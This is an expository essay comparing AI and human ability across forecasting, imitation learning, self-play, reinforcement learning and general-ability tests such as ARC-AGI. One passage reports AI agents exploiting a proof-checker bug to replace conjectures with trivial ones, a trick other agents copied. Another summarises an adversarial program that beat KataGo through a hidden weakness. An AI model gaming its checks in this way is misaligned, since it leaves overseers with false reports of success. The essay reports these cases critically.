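| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap almost disappeared in about a year, although the first four seasons had suggested that the professionals would stay ahead. Each season had around a hundred questions, so these averages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and the professionals' small lead that summer could easily have been due to chance. The results are consistent with either side being slightly better.

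The best individual forecasters are still human. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in the summer four did. The size of a bot team also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Many of the bots were not very good, and combining their forecasts with the best bots' forecasts made the result worse.

A second Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September AI systems took the first two places, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes that no AI had won the seasonal Cup before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares Cup results to exhibition matches because they are less strict than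 a direct contest on the same questions. Entrants also vary widely in their commitment. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, within the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of those who took the contest seriously.

A third comparison has drawn more criticism. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledged that its method of extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time.

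Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, stresses this weakness in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the people in the 2024 sample worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and says its own forecasters are more accurate because they work in teams and update often. It also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, an AI did only as well as the market, which superforecasters have often beaten. The company has a commercial interest, but copying is a real concern because a forecaster who only repeats the market adds nothing to it. The objection about old human forecasts does not apply to Metaculus's team contests, where both sides answer the same questions in the same season.

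Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, and that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. If Metaculus's professionals also use AI, the bots have matched people who had its help. De Neufville thinks the open question is how much human supervision the programs still need. The experiments on joint work suggest that even good forecasters may soon make the best programs' forecasts worse by adjusting them.

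### Tasks that leave no crossing date

All these histories concern tasks with a clear score. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* covers four games and one medical task, detecting signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs. Researchers chose such tasks because they could measure progress at them. A clear score also makes a task easier for a machine to learn, so machines have probably overtaken people at these tasks sooner than at most others. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers had tested programs for some measurable tasks only against experts, which leaves no record of when the machines passed beginners.

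A list of the dates when machines overtook people includes only tasks at which they have done so, so it can't show how often machines overtake people. Running a school, for example, has no date because no machine has run one and nobody agrees on how to score it. To estimate how often machines overtake people, one would have to list tasks in advance, including those without a score, and then wait to see at which ones they do.

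Even in forecasting, tests measure only part of the job. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers do not know how far this success extends to other kinds. These include conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Government ministers and company directors mostly need answers to conditional questions, which are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

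A machine can also outplay people on average and still have weaknesses that no good human player has. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found a weakness that ordinary matches had not revealed, and won more than 97% of its games by building a ring of stones that KataGo failed to recognise as a threat. The attacking program played ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

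Victories at single tasks do not show general ability. Chinook could not play chess, Rybka could not recognise a dog in a photograph, and engineers had to build a new machine each time. A person can learn all five tasks in the first table and decide which of them is worth doing. By building a hundred more such machines, engineers would show that they can replicate a hundred functions one at a time, but not that any machine could handle a task its builders had not prepared it for.

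Forecasting is a partial exception. The winning programs are specialised, but they are built around general language models that also write software and prove theorems. Alexander estimates that these models alone are only about six months behind the specialised programs. They reached the level of professionals even though nobody designed them to forecast elections the way engineers designed Deep Blue to play chess. That is better evidence about general ability than success at another game would be.

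## Experiments on whether a learner can exceed its human teachers

The language models behind the best forecasting programs learned mostly from text that people had written. Some critics argue that a system that learns by imitating people can at best become as good as the people it imitates, so its ability should level off near human level however large it gets.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model trained purely to imitate several experts will match their average score, if each expert answers an equal share of every kind of question and the training data is unlimited. Training pushes the model to match the frequencies in its data, so it gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do as a group. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60 on average.

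The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random in those proportions, that every expert covers the same questions, and that the model gets no information about which answers are right. If any of these assumptions fails, the model may be able to do better than its teachers.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

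10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many there are. And if a question is misleading enough that each independent judge has only a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

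A model that imitates many people can take a similar vote if its users change one setting, the temperature. The model gives each possible next move or word a probability p. At temperature τ, it chooses option i with probability

p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1, this leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three chess moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 66%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to over 99%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move.

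Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained language models on games written as lists of moves, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

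At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, though this is approximate because Lichess uses a related system. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

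The third model did not get past 1500, the rating Lichess gives to newcomers, so this method only took a model past weak players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In support, they found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which leaves less for a vote to cancel out. They also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

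### Combining what different people know

Real experts write about different subjects. Lawyers write more about law than about medicine, so their mistakes about medicine do limited harm to a model trained on the writing of all kinds of experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew some facts and had false beliefs about the rest.

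In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, yet the model that learned from them answered over 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because each question had many possible wrong answers. About 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones. A yes-or-no vote among experts this inaccurate would fail.

When the experts specialised and wrote more often about what they knew, the model could do even better. Even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts.

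The hardest test required combining facts from two experts. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in and another might know which country that town is in, but neither could name the person's country of birth. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

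These results refute the claim that an imitator can never do better than its best teacher. They are less helpful for judging whether machines could outperform large organised groups, because people in a group can also vote, specialise and combine what they know. A model does cover more fields than any real group has brought together. But Abreu and colleagues did not study how a learner might discover a skill that none of its teachers had.

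### Search and self-play

AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program, had no human teachers at all. It began with the rules of Go and a network that played at random. It then improved by playing against itself:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search tries out the promising moves and the likely replies, and consults the network about each new position. If a move keeps leading to bad positions, the search turns to others.
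3. The program plays a move that the search favours, and continues in this way until the game is over.
4. The rules of Go determine who has won.
5. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves the search favoured, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
6. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search finds that A loses a large group of stones eight moves later, so it selects B. After training on many positions like this, the network immediately gives B a high probability, and the next search can focus on what happens after B. Genewein and colleagues describe this loop as repeatedly distilling the results of search back into the network.

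In DeepMind's tests, search raised the finished network's Elo rating from 3,055, when it played its first guess, to 5,185. A successor, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It beat the chess program Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

The method depends on the fourth step. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of position as winning, the program will lose games from such positions, and training will correct the error. An essay has no win or loss to provide this correction, so a model that wrote essays and graded them itself could reinforce its existing preferences. Go is also quick to practise, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games, whereas each trial of a new drug takes months or years.

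A program that practises against itself may not discover a weakness that neither side exploits, even when the game has a clear win condition. This may be why KataGo, which learned largely through self-play, kept its weakness against rings of stones.

### Training on a model's own text

Language models can produce unlimited text, so developers could try to offset a shortage of human writing by training new models on the output of old ones. Genewein and colleagues cite Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) as evidence that doing this naively and repeatedly makes performance level off and can even make it worse.

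Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact. If a model reproduces that frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 passages for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and the successor will never learn it. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%. Real models also add errors, which their successors copy.

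Developers can prevent much of the damage by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it, so that every generation of models trains on the original passages. But this doesn't by itself explain how a model could become better than its sources.

Checking the output can do more. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, 200 of them correct, and developers train the next model only on the solutions a checker accepts. The table shows how much the result depends on the checker.

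| Checker | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Accepts 60% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| Accepts 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Never wrong | 200 | 0 | 100% |

A good checker gives the model information it lacked, as the rules of Go do for AlphaGo Zero. For a political strategy, however, even the 60% checker may be an optimistic assumption.

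Models can also learn to exploit a checker's faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent exploited a bug in the automatic proof checker to replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Training a new model on every "proof" the checker accepted would have taught the model to cheat.

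### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks checks a model's attempts during training and makes those that pass more likely. Models trained this way are much better at mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether these models had gained new abilities or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

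To find out, they compared models' success in one attempt with their success in many. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises that rate to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem sometimes before training.

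In an invented case, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems before training. After training, it has a 70% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

| | Problems solved in one attempt, on average | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 100 |
| After training | 42 | 60 |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one training run, success in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell. On one hard competition, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's written solutions improved results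 at every number of attempts.

Reinforcement learning might still exceed human level even if Yue and colleagues are right. Once in 10,000 attempts, a model might produce a proof that no person has found. Someone with a reliable proof checker could pick out that proof, which is an instance of Ashby's point about selection. Training that made the proof appear in half of all attempts would add no new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, but the model would then produce a superhuman result regularly.

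Improved reliability is also hard to separate from new ability. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy at each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build longer chains of reasoning that it did not produce before.

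### Replies and later experiments

One dispute concerns right answers reached by bad reasoning, which are more common when a model gets hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that the original models often solved mathematics problems this way, and that the comparison changes if only answers with sound reasoning count. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest school problems that the original model solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. Neither finding is conclusive, because their check covered few problems and the reply relied on a fairly small language model to judge the reasoning.

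*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the total score hides real gains. Developers typically let a model try each training problem eight or sixteen times. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably around 1/8, so it will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's attempts less varied, so that it can no longer solve some other problems.

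Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. A few of the new solutions may have been luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The overall scores are therefore better evidence. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it scored higher than the original model on difficult tests that allowed 256 attempts per problem.

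They then developed a method that concentrates training on the problems where the model can gain the most. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the original model solved 16 problems within 256 attempts, one trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning solved 14, and one trained with the new method solved 19. On three other tests, the model trained with the new method roughly equalled the original at 256 attempts.

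Standard methods have particular trouble with problems that a model always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why. A common method judges each attempt against the others on the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the attempts and σ is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training favours the successes. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and gets 0 (in practice, a tiny number added to σ prevents division by zero), so the model learns nothing from the problems where it most needs a new idea.

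Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model written solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the edge of its ability, then applying reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times. Averaged over five models, the success rate within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas standard training lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from a teacher, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning can achieve alone.

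To control what their models already knew, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small ones from scratch on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on such problems but did not increase the number they could solve given 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, however, the models also solved more problems with up to 20. This explains much of the disagreement, because Yang Yue and colleagues had tested models in the original study on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

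*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) likewise found that models could master families of problems they had never solved, if training first gave partial credit and only later required complete solutions. The models still failed when a problem needed a fundamentally different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. It also found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

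Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to link three to five sub-problems if earlier training had included examples with two. Without those examples, they did not improve at all, even though they could solve each sub-problem on its own. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found such examples unnecessary.

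Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that hard problems most extend what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. The forgetting can outweigh the gains in a familiar field, but the gains are visible in an unfamiliar one because the model has little to forget.

Evidence from inside the models is limited. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but did by the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta found that a one-billion-parameter model got no better at representing reasoning mistakes internally, and concluded that training only helps a model use what it already has. Yet in their experiment the share of problems solved within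 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

On balance, this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and can add abilities just beyond that. However, the experiments used fairly small models. According to Genewein and colleagues, the leading developers have started to use as much computing power after pretraining as during it, or more. AI has also recently solved open mathematical problems, which makes it hard to believe that its abilities are capped at what people have already worked out.

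### The abstraction barrier

A machine could solve open problems and still depend on concepts that people invented. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained on what people have produced cannot form new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues attribute it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that someone who experiences the physical world must first decide what the symbols stand for.

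Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a current model is trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Isaac Newton. The model would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. On this view, today's models do well on tests because they have mastered concepts that people spent millennia extracting from the world.

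They are probably right about the model, but the comparison is demanding. No scholar in 1660 could have derived general relativity from a library either. The theory took more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and observations by many people. A fairer test would require a shorter step, such as deriving universal gravitation from Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, or would let the machine make its own observations.

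Nobody could run the original experiment as described, because far too little writing survives from before Newton. A cut-off around 1900 would leave much more text, and researchers could test whether the model produces something like special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. They would have to exclude later editions and modern footnotes from the training data and avoid questions that hint at the answer. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might be too small or trained on too little text.

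AlphaZero is a partial counterexample because it learned without human games and had to find its own ways of telling good positions from bad ones. Lerchner could reply that its programmers had already turned the game into symbols by specifying the board, the pieces and the legal moves. The real test would be whether a machine can find useful new concepts in raw data from cameras and other instruments, which nobody has turned into symbols beforehand.

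Genewein and colleagues think that if the barrier is real, machines might overcome it by learning from interacting with the physical world. That would be slow, because faster computers do not speed up the physical experiments needed to develop new scientific concepts.

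## Tests of general ability

A machine can beat every Go player or prove a new theorem and still fail at a task that nobody prepared it for. Researchers use broad tests to estimate how often this happens. Some measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar, and others score many mental abilities at once. The results mean little unless general ability exists, and some researchers doubt that even people have it.

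### Are people general thinkers?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people seem general only because they judge generality by what people can do. Evolution prepared humans to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for a computer than walking. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player in history, but it is not difficult to write a program that plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much better at it than other people.

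Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence means doing well in all computable environments, which the Legg-Hutter score measures. Hassabis and Musk make the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

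Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if the brain is general in this idealised sense, a real person has a finite life, memory and attention span, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a panel of 30 switches that controls a lamp has about a billion settings. If there is no pattern to which settings turn the lamp on, the only way to learn the rule is to memorise the lamp's state for every setting, which would take 34 years at one setting per second. Nearly all the possible rules have no pattern.

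That is true of machines as well as people. A computer could store the whole list, but it could not predict the lamp's state for a setting it had never seen. The argument therefore has little bearing on whether machines will outperform people at the tasks people do. If human abilities cover only a small part of what is possible, a machine needs to cover only that part. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. This is a more ambitious goal than matching a median adult.

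Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. With a fixed budget, a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins should do better at it than one that also has to fold laundry. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem concerns average performance over all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help with each of them. A general system can also use a specialised program when it needs one, as an engineer uses a calculator.

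### One scale or many

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. Kelly also thinks every design involves trade-offs, so no single mind can be best at everything. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class are stronger, faster and more precise than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything the person does.

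Even if ability has many dimensions, a machine that did better than a person on every one would be ahead however they were weighted. Kelly's case therefore depends on the trade-offs between dimensions, which are milder for software than for physical machines. A crane cannot also serve as a sewing machine, but one computer can hold both a chess program and a translation program if it has enough storage.

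In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply a similar view to testing. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its abilities are uneven in ways that no person's are, sometimes even within a single subject. They argue that any single score for general intelligence would depend on an arbitrary choice of which tasks to include and how to weight them.

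They conclude that a bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. They also conclude that an excellent result on one kind of test does not show that a system has broad abilities. IQ tests may be informative about people because people who are good at puzzles tend to have other abilities too, but these abilities may not go together in a machine.

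Both conclusions are sound, although many failures at unrelated tasks would still be strong evidence of a lack of generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. This is less convincing, because a different architecture is a good reason to expect different weaknesses, but not to expect that engineers will never fix them.

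### Working out a rule from a few examples

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be that all the coloured shapes fall to the bottom of the grid.

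Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other tasks does not help. The rules involve only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the tasks contain no language. Having read the whole internet should therefore give a system little advantage.

Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores on the original ARC-AGI test stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Scores rose once systems did more work on each task, for instance by trying long chains of reasoning. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

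ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, combines several rules in a single task. In one task, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues tried out candidate tasks on about 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. People as a group can therefore solve the whole test, but individuals succeeded in only about 66% of their attempts.

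In May 2025 o3 scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues regard as no better than noise. By December the best commercial model that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had verified scored 37.6%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The people who tried out the tasks had a far lower success rate.

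It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from a better ability to learn new things. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The hidden test will then contain little that is new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours in a puzzle it had received only as numbers. The instructions explained neither the colour code nor the puzzle's source.

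Another reason for caution is that a small specialised system can score well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles without general ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in a 2026 contest. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, although the two results may not be strictly comparable. Such a small model could not write software or diagnose an illness. A good score is more impressive from a model that can also do many other things.

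### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on squares. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win, so the player has to experiment, figure out how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the test.

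The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a system completes, it earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline for that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. If it takes five times as many, it gets 4%, and testers stop runs that go much beyond this. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

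A system that completed only the first level of every game, using twice as many actions as people need, would score about 1.7%. At the launch in March, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so these models made very little progress in the games.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score had risen to 7.78% by July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. All these results come from the standard test setup, on games that ARC Prize keeps private. Some models do much better with a different setup.

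| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why the setup matters so much

The two setups differ in what a model can remember from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses software from the model's developer, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

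Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7% on the standard setup with reasoning set to maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did poorly at these games until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Chollet told The Decoder that testing models with different settings may put some at a disadvantage, but that this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

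The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. It also contains nothing designed for these games. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different developers, and it shows that models are not yet good at deciding what they will need to know later. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup too.

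On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out people who gave up or got stuck. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it was usually about as efficient as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its unfinished plans, written in a compact shorthand of its own.

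Scores achieved with software written for the test are harder to interpret, because some of the intelligence may come from the software's designers. In early trials, researchers built such software after seeing only three of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the software. Zeng and colleagues' software makes a model write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happens in the game. They report about 99% on the public games, but these are easier than the private ones, and any designer can study them.

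A well-designed system can score highly with little computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around a freely available model, that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with a single graphics card and nine hours. The system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, which gave it a reliable memory without access to a developer's hidden features. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so it is good evidence about what AI systems can do, but weak evidence about what one model can do in an unfamiliar situation without such help.

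### Scores for each mental ability

ARC-AGI focuses on learning and planning. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025), covers a broader range of abilities. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. The paper scores ten abilities, each weighted 10%, and a total of 100% corresponds to a well-educated adult's range of abilities.

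| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

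The total more than doubled in about two years, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. This ability covers lasting learning from experience, such as remembering a colleague's preferences or what went wrong last week. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and models have since improved greatly at several of the other abilities, so its total is a poor measure of late-2026 systems.

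If developers raised the other nine abilities to full marks, the total would be 90%, even though the system still could not learn anything lasting on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. An alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which would give this system 0%. That seems too harsh, because a person with amnesia can still translate a letter. Which score is more accurate depends on the job.

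Developers can partly make up for the missing ability by giving a model saved notes and a long record of earlier work to read. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this help can be enough for a game that a person finishes in 20 minutes, but not whether it would be enough for a job in which someone builds up experience over ten years.

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues, avoids the problem by reporting a separate percentile for each faculty instead of a single total. A system at the 99th percentile for nine faculties and the 1st for learning would average about the 89th, but its profile would show the weakness. Burnell and colleagues propose a way to construct such profiles but do not rank current models.

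Both schemes have the weakness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel identify in IQ tests. A few memory tasks can measure a person's memory fairly well because people who do well at them usually do well at others, but a machine might do well at only those tasks. Testers can reduce this risk by using many varied tasks for each ability and keeping the tasks secret.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

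A test also becomes less informative when its answers end up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems it has never seen, but remembers the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) instead of 50%. Leaks are hard to rule out for public tests. Landgrebe and Smith use such leaks to argue that benchmark scores do not support claims about general intelligence. They cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the hidden option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before.

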